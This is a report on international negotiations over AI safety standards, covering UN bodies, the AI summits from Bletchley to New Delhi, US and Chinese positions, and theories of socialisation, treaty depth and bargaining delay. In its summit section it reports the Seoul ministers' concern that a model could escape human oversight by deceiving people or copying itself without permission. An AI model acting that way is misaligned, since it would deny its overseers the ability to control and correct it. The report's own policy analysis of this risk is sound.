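# Negotiating international AI safety standards when governments will not move

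## Who is negotiating AI safety standards, and under what rules

In international talks on AI safety standards, governments try to agree on requirements for testing, designing, limiting or reporting on AI systems. The talks began in 2014, when members of a UN weapons convention met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. They have since spread to the UN General Assembly, a series of AI summits, regional bodies, technical committees and bilateral talks between the United States and China. Some have produced texts, while others have stalled because one or a few governments refuse what most of the others accept.

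This report calls such a government a holdout rather than a "regime", because diplomats use "regime" both for a government and for a set of international rules, such as the climate regime. A holdout's position is entrenched once the government has kept it over several rounds and tied it to doctrine, domestic supporters or its own reputation, so that dropping it would be damaging. Whether another round can change such a position depends partly on what kind of standard is proposed and on how the negotiating body makes decisions.

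### Treaty, declaration, specification

People at these talks use "standard" for things with very different legal weight. The strongest is a duty in a binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted one such treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A state that ratifies it must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

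A political commitment creates no such obligation. In November 2023, governments at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, issued a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose systems. A government that ignores the declaration risks only embarrassment. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats most of what governments have agreed on AI as soft law of this sort. He also finds that states decide what to discuss, accept and carry out, however many companies and campaigners attend.

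Then there are technical specifications, which engineers write and companies follow by choice, or because a customer or regulator asks for them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, adopted one in March 2025 under the label F.748.44. It covers the benchmarking of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and its backers bill it as the first international standard of its kind, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

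A government can refuse a duty in a treaty while its own companies follow much the same requirement in a specification, so a refusal is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of standard the government refused. Hardly anyone expects a global treaty soon. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

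### The forums

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Legal force of the output | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part | Co-chairs write a summary; the General Assembly sets the mandate, by consensus or by vote | None | First session July 2026; second on 3–4 May 2027 |
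| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The experts settle their own report | None; its reports may not prescribe policy | Preliminary report July 2026; members' terms run to February 2029 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (autonomous weapons) | Nearly 130 states | Consensus | A protocol would bind the states that join it | Expert group's mandate ran to the review conference of November 2026 |
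| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Political commitment | Last met in New Delhi, February 2026 |
| Council of Europe | 46 member states; the EU and 11 other states also negotiated | Drafters seek consensus; ministers can adopt by two-thirds majority | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect |
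| ISO/IEC joint committee on AI | National standards bodies | No sustained opposition in committee, then a ballot | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Permanent committee, at work since 2017 |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Political understanding | Hotline for high-risk incidents agreed in September 2026 |

A single government's power to block an agreement varies greatly between these bodies. In the weapons talks, one objection prevents the text from being adopted. In the General Assembly, a majority can outvote a government that objects but cannot bind it, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. At a summit, the other governments can sign without it.

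The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also each started a grouping. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Both give governments another forum for discussing AI safety, though neither is mainly a safety negotiation.

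### How a round works

A negotiating round starts with a mandate, the decision that sets what a negotiating body may produce and by when. The UN's own AI process is a convenient example because several of the drafts are public. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political text on digital cooperation, in which they decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They left the details to later talks, which opened in New York in January 2025. Spain and Costa Rica were the co-facilitators, the delegations responsible for drafting the text.

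Whoever is responsible for the text circulates a draft, delegations ask for changes, and wording the parties have not agreed on goes into square brackets. In the invented clause "States [shall] [may] report serious AI incidents", for example, they have not agreed whether reporting is mandatory or optional. A facilitator can also skip the brackets and issue a new revision after each set of meetings. The AI resolution went through at least four revisions.

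Revisions to the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) gradually excluded military AI from the entire process. The second revision used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The third, published on 24 June 2025, applied the limit to the new resolution itself, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted at the time. By the fourth draft, of 17 July, the exclusion also covered everything the panel and the dialogue might do, and the final text kept that wording.

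The other change concerned a further resolution on AI governance. Under the third revision, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed two co-facilitators to lead consultations on it. The fourth revision dropped this, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a note by a civil-society project that followed the talks. The adopted text instead provides for consultations in the second year of the dialogue "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The outcome is meant to feed into other discussions rather than a resolution. The drafts do not show which delegations wanted this change.

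Delegates seldom act on their own authority. Their governments instruct them on what they may accept, and if a proposal goes further, they have to consult their government and often wait for a reply. They tend to settle the last disputed wording, which the draft marks in brackets, in closed session, where there is no public record and a delegate can suggest a compromise without publicly endorsing it.

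What a delegate says in open session, what her instructions allow and what her government would finally accept can be very different. Suppose a delegate's stated position is that her government will never accept compulsory incident reporting. Her instructions may already permit a voluntary scheme, and her government might accept a narrow duty to report only the gravest incidents if the alternative were no agreement. That narrow duty would then be the government's reservation point, negotiation theorists' term for the least favourable deal a party would accept rather than have none. The delegate has good reason to hide it from other delegations, since a counterpart who knew it would offer nothing better.

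The last step is adoption. Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a text only if no party formally objects, but no party has to approve it explicitly. The chair asks for objections and, if there are none, uses a formula like the one in the United Nations transcript of a September 2025 Security Council debate on AI, where the president settled a point of procedure by saying: "There being no objection, it is so decided." A government that dislikes the text can stay silent and explain afterwards what it did not mean to concede.

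The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to mistake that for giving up its priorities. The United States let the resolution pass, although it was willing to stand alone that day. The same morning, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Within six months, the United States was objecting to the bodies the AI resolution had set up.

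### The panel, the Geneva session and the next one

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. It issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation on subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and the lack of computing power and skills in poorer countries. Its regular output is a summary by two co-chairs.

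The United States objected even to these mild powers. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* notes that America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have stopped the appointments.

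The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The organisers had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking suggests that many governments came to Geneva for something other than a safety standard, which matters to anyone hoping to bargain with them.

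The session ended without a negotiated text, and its mandate did not call for one. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format". What came out, in September, was the co-chairs' summary. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out (ODET is the UN office for digital technologies):

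- AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene.

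These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government committed to them. The one on human rights also seems to have less support in the national statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found explicit references to human rights law in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. It concludes that universal access to AI technology is the only theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) is harsher, describing a polite surface consensus that hid complete disagreement about what AI governance is for.

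The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than the one in Geneva because they must run the consultations on "common understandings" that the resolution prescribes. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says the result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. It also says the first co-chairs had already conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue, so a government that wanted the Dialogue to end could wait for the review without having to win an argument against it.

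### The positions of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France, then president of the Security Council, convened a ministerial meeting on the risks of the most advanced models. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

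The United States rejected any step towards common rules, and its position is entrenched on the definition above. Donald Trump told the Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, The Irish Times reported, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier that "we totally reject" global governance of AI. He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. US domestic policy is consistent with this position. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing.

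American officials have given more than one reason for opposing global AI governance. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The American delegate who called the February vote complained of "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the organisation to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian work, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. When reporters asked Trump about working more closely with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

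The options for other governments depend on which of these reasons matters most. If the objection is to the UN's competence, they can try forum shifting, which means taking a blocked subject to another body with different members or a different decision rule. If the objection is to bureaucracy, a light voluntary scheme might pass. If the reason is a wish to keep a lead in AI, no redrafting will resolve it. The United States does lead in computing power. The UN panel's report put its share among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent, and China's at 15 per cent.

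At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with the UN in an important role. He said institutional guardrails would preserve peace and security while countries balanced the technology's potential against its dangers. He also criticized "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica, and said every country should be free to choose its AI suppliers. If "consensus-based" means a formal consensus rule, either China or the United States could block any provision it disliked.

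Smaller and middle-sized states asked for more. The leaders of Norway and Finland, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, issued a call that more than 20 leaders endorsed and China did not. It proposes mandatory independent safety testing before companies deploy new frontier models, and international reporting of incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the climate convention. He argued that the UN is the only top-level institution that every state belongs to, and that collective action best protects what they share. The Irish Times attributes such proposals to a wish to keep AI from being controlled solely by a few companies or a couple of major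 powers.

In Geneva in July, the European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU's statement also tied AI to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China also wants common frameworks, but its stated reason is fair inclusion. It says developing countries should help shape the rules and get the computing power, training and access they need to benefit.

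The governments that favour global rules do not all want the same ones. Some want compulsory testing with verification, while others want computing power and a say in decisions. States of both kinds voted for the panel in February, but they would find it much harder to agree on the text of a safety standard, even if the United States took no part in the talks.

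## The view that repeated talks change what governments want

People who argue for another round of talks usually assume that what a government wants can change while it negotiates. On this view, delegates learn more about the danger, their governments tire of explaining why they refuse, and wording that looked too strong in the first year looks ordinary by the fourth. If this is right, even a round that ends without agreement can be worth holding, because the terms a holdout government would actually accept may have changed.

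Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gave a confident version of this argument. Writing between the second and third AI summits, he expected international rules to grow in small steps. Government institutes would first evaluate the most advanced models, the summits would then develop safeguards, and an international agency would eventually monitor countries' compliance. He allowed that this could take decades, as it did with nuclear energy, but he thought existing bodies would create their own pressure to close loopholes and prevent free-riding. However, his main incentive for a reluctant state was a material reward, access to advanced AI chips, rather than the talks themselves.

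### How meetings might change a position

Some governments refuse a standard because they doubt the danger. Evidence can weaken their refusal if it comes from people they trust. The main attempt to supply such evidence on AI safety is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the report is meant to give policymakers a shared, science-based understanding of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UN scientific panel now has a similar job.

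An assessment like this helps negotiators by narrowing what they have to argue about. If two delegations accept the same account of how far current models can help someone make a biological weapon, they may still disagree about compulsory testing, but neither can defend its position by saying the risk is imaginary. The assessment is much less useful with a government that accepts the risk but still refuses the rules because it expects to lose a lead by following them.

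Attending talks over a long period may also change the officials. They acquire expertise, get to know their counterparts and build careers around the subject, so they have something to lose if the talks collapse. The UK government noted in May 2024 that the United States, Japan and Singapore had launched AI safety institutes after Britain set up its own. These institutes employ people whose work depends partly on foreign colleagues and who can argue for cooperation inside their own governments. But they do not write a delegation's instructions, and new political leaders can ignore their advice.

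A government that holds out alone loses status even when nobody punishes it. It has to justify itself at every meeting and may lose influence over a text that the others will adopt anyway. This pressure depends heavily on who else refuses. A middle-sized country is less exposed if it refuses alongside the United States, and it may even gain something from Washington by doing so.

Diplomats also like to reuse wording. Once governments have agreed on a phrase, anyone who wants to remove it has to give a reason, while those who want to keep it can point to the earlier text. So a vague promise in one round can become the minimum for the next.

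Voluntary commitments can become binding for a related reason. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. A company that has already paid to develop such thresholds has less reason to fight a law requiring them, and it may welcome one that puts the same cost on its competitors.

Of these mechanisms, scientific evidence and years of contact might change what a government wants, while status and inherited wording only make it harder to refuse. The best-known study of the question, on China and arms control, centres on this difference.

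### China in the arms-control bodies

Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), asked why governments sometimes cooperate when it goes against their material power interests. He studied China's participation in international security bodies from 1980 to 2000. China was a good test because it was new to these bodies and had inherited from the Mao era a view of world politics as a contest for power. If meetings could change how such a government behaved on matters that affected its military strength, they could plausibly change how other governments behaved too.

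Johnston distinguished three ways this might happen. In mimicking, a new member copies the others because it does not yet know how to behave. In social influence, a government conforms to win praise or avoid criticism, although its opinion of the policy has not changed. In persuasion, officials come to believe that the policy is right.

To separate these from ordinary self-interest, he looked for side payments and sanctions. A state that joins an agreement because someone offered it technology or threatened its trade has not been socialised in his sense. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of the book, reports that Johnston acknowledged that other states sometimes offered side payments. He focused on the cases that payments and threats did not explain, and his evidence for those came largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials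 between 1996 and 2001.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the hardest of these cases to explain by material interests alone. A test ban tends to preserve the existing ranking of nuclear powers, and China had carried out 45 tests while the United States had carried out more than a thousand. China still signed in September 1996. Johnston attributes this to social influence. He argues that Chinese leaders wanted their country to look like a responsible major power and did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most states supported.

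Johnston explains China's acceptance of the landmine protocol in much the same way. The protocol, amended in 1996, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. China had long land borders and regarded mines as a cheap way to defend them, yet it accepted restrictions on their use. It did not join the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, and Olson lists that refusal among the cases Johnston himself recognised as possible evidence against his theory. Concern for its image may therefore have led China to accept restrictions without persuading it that the weapon was unacceptable.

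The main objection to Johnston's inference is that he reaches it largely by elimination. If he finds no bribe and no threat, he credits social pressure with the result. But a good reputation can also bring material benefits, such as trade and investment, and a calculating government might have signed to gain them. Signing may also have required China to give up less than it appears. China signed the test ban two months after finishing a series of tests, and it chose to postpone some of the landmine protocol's expensive technical requirements, which the protocol allowed for up to nine years.

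The interviews only partly answer this objection. Officials have reasons to describe their government as responsible rather than calculating, and Chinese security policy is highly secret, a difficulty Johnston conceded. Olson also doubts that anyone could easily collect evidence that the three processes caused the change in policy.

Influence may also run the other way. Olson complains that the book ignores how contact with China changed the other participants. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) develops a similar point from Johnston's later work. China and the United States each accept some parts of the international order and contest others, so it is hard to tell who is socialising whom. Repeated talks meant to wear down a holdout may therefore move the majority instead.

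### Four summits and their texts

The AI summits are the obvious place to test this view for AI safety, because governments have met four times in a little over two years and the texts are public. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but it took the arrival of ChatGPT and a new concern with extreme risks to bring one about.

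| Text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, misuse and loss of control |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with AI companies | Yes | Yes | No | Governments and developers to work together on testing |
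| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Support for safety institutes; safety ranked with innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Named severe risks; plan to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | General support for "trust and safety"; nothing on frontier or catastrophic risk |
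| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; no mention of "safety" or "risk" |

At the Bletchley summit, China signed a general warning about frontier AI, published as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It did not join a second statement from the same summit, on practical cooperation between governments and developers, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Only ten countries and the EU supported that statement, and the same eleven parties signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. China was outside this smaller group from the beginning, so its absence in Seoul is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it first appears.

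The safety wording was most detailed at Seoul. The ministerial statement, which Australia's Department of Industry published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two kinds of severe risk. A model could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

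So far, this looks like the process Belfield described. By May 2024, the general concern of November 2023 had become a list of dangerous capabilities, with a deadline for the next step.

That step is missing from the Paris statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it contains no threshold proposals. The only specific AI risk the signatories promise to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity. Most of the statement concerns access, open models, jobs, energy and sustainable development.

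The New Delhi declaration dropped even the reference to earlier summits. The text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. It uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In a short section on secure and trusted AI, governments recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures and of a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments.

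The summits' wording on safety slipped quickly. In Seoul and Paris, governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but in New Delhi they wanted it "secure, trustworthy and robust". Nothing in the way the summits work makes agreed wording the minimum for the next round, so no one had to defend removing "safe". Each host prepares a new text under a new theme (safety, then action, then impact), so a government that dislikes last year's wording only has to keep it from being added again, rather than have it deleted.

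The International AI Safety Report did not stop the decline either. Its interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports. The full report appeared before Paris and a second edition before New Delhi, yet neither summit declaration cites it. Governments may still have read it and changed policies at home, but it was also supposed to give delegations facts to start negotiating from, and the published declarations do not use it that way.

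### Learning, elections or weaker texts

A government would count as having learned if it accepted wording it had earlier refused, with the same leadership in power and nobody paying or threatening it. Johnston applied a similar standard to China. On the public record, none of the three governments that matter most here has met this standard at the summits.

The Biden administration signed at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but whatever American officials learned there did not remain policy after the administration changed. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and, within days, his administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with one aimed at American dominance (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). Three weeks later, the United States declined to sign at the Paris summit. According to the Law Gazette, it did not give its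 reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Changes in the text, rather than an election, can explain why the same administration signed in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel, endorsed coordination in international governance and called for AI based on human rights. The New Delhi declaration leaves all of this out and adds respect for national sovereignty. Washington endorsed it nine days after voting against the appointment of the UN panel's experts, and its delegation repeated at the summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI. The American position does not appear to have changed. The other governments had produced a text that did not conflict with it.

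British behaviour is more puzzling. The government changed between Seoul and Paris, but the new one had promised to regulate advanced AI development more, though Ritchie and colleagues note that by 2025 it had yet to do so. The government said it refused the Paris text because the text was too weak. In a letter, a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The government had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had not turned against the summit as a whole.

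That explanation fits badly with the British signature in New Delhi. The later declaration is no clearer on governance, and it contains little on security beyond a remark that understanding the subject better remains important. Either the British government lowered its demands, or something other than the weakness of the text had influenced its decision in Paris. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with partners in the United States.

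The same report has the best evidence that isolation harms a government. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, warned that Britain was endangering its credibility as a leader on safe AI. Johnston thought this sort of criticism had moved China in 1996. It may have contributed to Britain's return in New Delhi, although by then Britain gave up almost nothing by signing. The United States had also refused in Paris, so Britain never faced the full embarrassment of refusing alone.

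China is the most useful comparison because its leadership did not change. It signed at Bletchley, was missing from both Seoul texts, then signed in Paris and New Delhi. This could mean that China accepts broad statements but avoids detailed ones on testing, or that it stays out of groups built around US allies. The lists of signatories don't show which explanation is right, or even whether China refused to sign. Brazil and Ireland also backed the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the Seoul ministerial list, and Ireland's absence is unlikely to mean that it opposes AI safety efforts, particularly since the EU signed.

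Weaker texts therefore explain more of the pattern than learning does, and the American election explains much of the break in Paris. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did dozens of others. Participation did grow, but the wider group agreed on a text that had almost dropped the original subject. This looks more like the majority moving towards the holdout than the reverse.

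Defenders of repeated talks can reply that the AI summits may involve too little contact for socialisation. Johnston studied two decades, and the arms-control bodies he studied held long sessions with specialised delegations. The AI summits last a few days, take place about once a year and change hosts each time. On this argument, the institutes that test models matter more than the leaders' declarations, because their staff can work together between summits. The argument is plausible, but it implies that the summits themselves are a poor way to change a government's position, and it leaves open what happens when the institutes' conclusions conflict with their governments' instructions.

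Summits are also becoming less frequent. Belfield expected one every six to twelve months. The gap was about six months before Seoul, nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi, and it will be sixteen before the next summit, which NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) dates to 21 and 22 June 2027. That summit's priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, so safety is on the programme again. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

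Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that, to save money, the Swiss will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. That probably reduces the pressure on governments that care about their image, since fewer leaders will be there to praise or embarrass them. The summit could still help by setting up lasting partnerships, joint roadmaps and stable processes for international dialogue, which the Swiss say they want and which are roughly what the series has lacked. They could start with the unfinished work on risk thresholds, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris.

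## The view that talks only record interests formed elsewhere

Sceptics about negotiation think governments arrive with interests that their industries, armed forces and voters have already shaped. Governments then agree only where those interests overlap, and the text they sign records the overlap. Sceptics would therefore have expected the risk thresholds planned in Seoul to disappear before Paris. If they are right, another round of talks will not change a holdout's position, although a change in its economy, its leadership or the technology might.

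### Promises that cost little to keep

States keep most of the agreements they make. By the mid-1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded, optimistically, that states comply with little threat of punishment. They argued that states that fall short usually do so because the wording is vague, because they lack money or skills, or because of economic changes they can't control. Two of the group's leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, thought that persuasion and argument were the main means of getting states to comply. This would be good news for AI safety, since it is hard to imagine who would punish the United States or China.

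Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one they expect to be broken. The paper illustrated the problem with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and at fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestra may have switched to easier music.

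Downs and his co-authors use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty. High compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that the treaty achieved anything.

They also worked through an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can agree to any equal cut. Either can gain for a while by cheating, and the other can respond by suspending the agreement. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. The largest cut that any threat can protect is about 37 per cent, and that requires a threat to end cooperation for good. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so a deeper agreement needs a heavier punishment.

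By this measure, the New Delhi declaration is extremely shallow. Mint's February 2026 opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* described it as language that countries "can sign up to without changing a thing". A count of violations would probably show excellent compliance. The American signature fits this account, because the text called for nothing that Washington opposed. China signed the nuclear test ban two months after finishing a series of tests, which could be another example, though Johnston credits that signature to social influence. Compulsory independent testing before release, which Norway and Finland want, would be much deeper for the United States, where developers decide whether to give the government early access.

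Depth is difficult to measure, however, because it depends on what a state would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation when the treaty was signed, or from the trend before it, and concede that either estimate is crude. Both are especially unreliable for AI, where testing practices can change within months. A company that tests its models today may do so because of a promise made in Seoul, or because its customers insist. Downs and colleagues object to the inference that demanding agreements would work equally well without enforcement, but they do not dismiss shallow agreements as worthless.

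### Reasons to attend without wanting a deal

Governments keep sending delegations to talks that they expect to fail. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that states also negotiate for side effects, meaning benefits that the talks bring even without an agreement. A government might want to delay a decision, make propaganda or gather intelligence about the other side.

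Governments can benefit from AI talks that produce no agreement. A government under pressure to regulate its companies can say it is waiting for the international process to finish, and one that expects to be stronger next year gains from every inconclusive session. Speeches at the UN reach smaller countries that are deciding whose AI systems to buy. Delegates can also learn a lot from other delegations' questions, including which capabilities worry them and how much they know about foreign laboratories.

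A lack of enforcement gives governments another reason to negotiate without meaning it. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect every possible deal to be unenforceable. Such a state can hold out forever without losing anything, or concede on the first day and ignore what it signed. Serious negotiations should therefore be more common on subjects where states think they can catch and punish cheats.

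It is hard to show that a particular government is negotiating for side effects. A delegation that wants delay behaves much like one that is waiting for a better offer, since both attend, ask for more consultations and accept nothing. Iklé's explanation also fits the United States less well than one might expect, because a government that uses talks to buy time has good reason to praise them, and American officials openly reject global governance of AI. It may fit governments that call for a global framework but avoid detailed commitments, though they could also be doing so because they prefer general principles.

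### A waiting game

People who favour repeated talks often assume that governments cooperate more readily when they will deal with each other for decades, because each has more to lose if it cheats and the others retaliate. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. Fearon accepts that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes a deal harder to reach. When the terms will last for decades, even a slight advantage is worth a lot, so each side has a reason to hold out for its own version.

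Earlier theorists had mostly asked how states enforce a deal. Fearon added a first stage, in which states bargain over which deal to enforce. He modelled this stage as a war of attrition, a game in which each side waits for the other to give in and both lose by waiting.

A simplified version has two governments, each with its own preferred AI safety standard. A government gets *h* if its preferred standard wins and *l* if it concedes, where *h* is larger than *l* and both are better than having no standard. A deal loses value at a yearly rate *r* while they wait.

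In a balanced standoff, neither government gains by conceding slightly earlier or later. The yearly loss from waiting, *r* × *l*, must therefore equal the other side's yearly rate of concession times the extra value of winning, *h* − *l*. This means each side concedes at a yearly rate of *r* × *l* / (*h* − *l*). Either concession ends the game, so the two rates add, and the expected delay is (*h* − *l*) / (2 × *r* × *l*) years.

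| Value of winning (*h*) | Value of conceding (*l*) | Yearly loss from delay (*r*) | Each side's concession rate | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 a year | 10 years |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 a year | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 a year | 2.5 years |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *h*, *l* or *r* for a real AI standard. The delay is an average. With the figures in the top row, half of all standoffs would end within seven years, but about one in seven would last more than 20.

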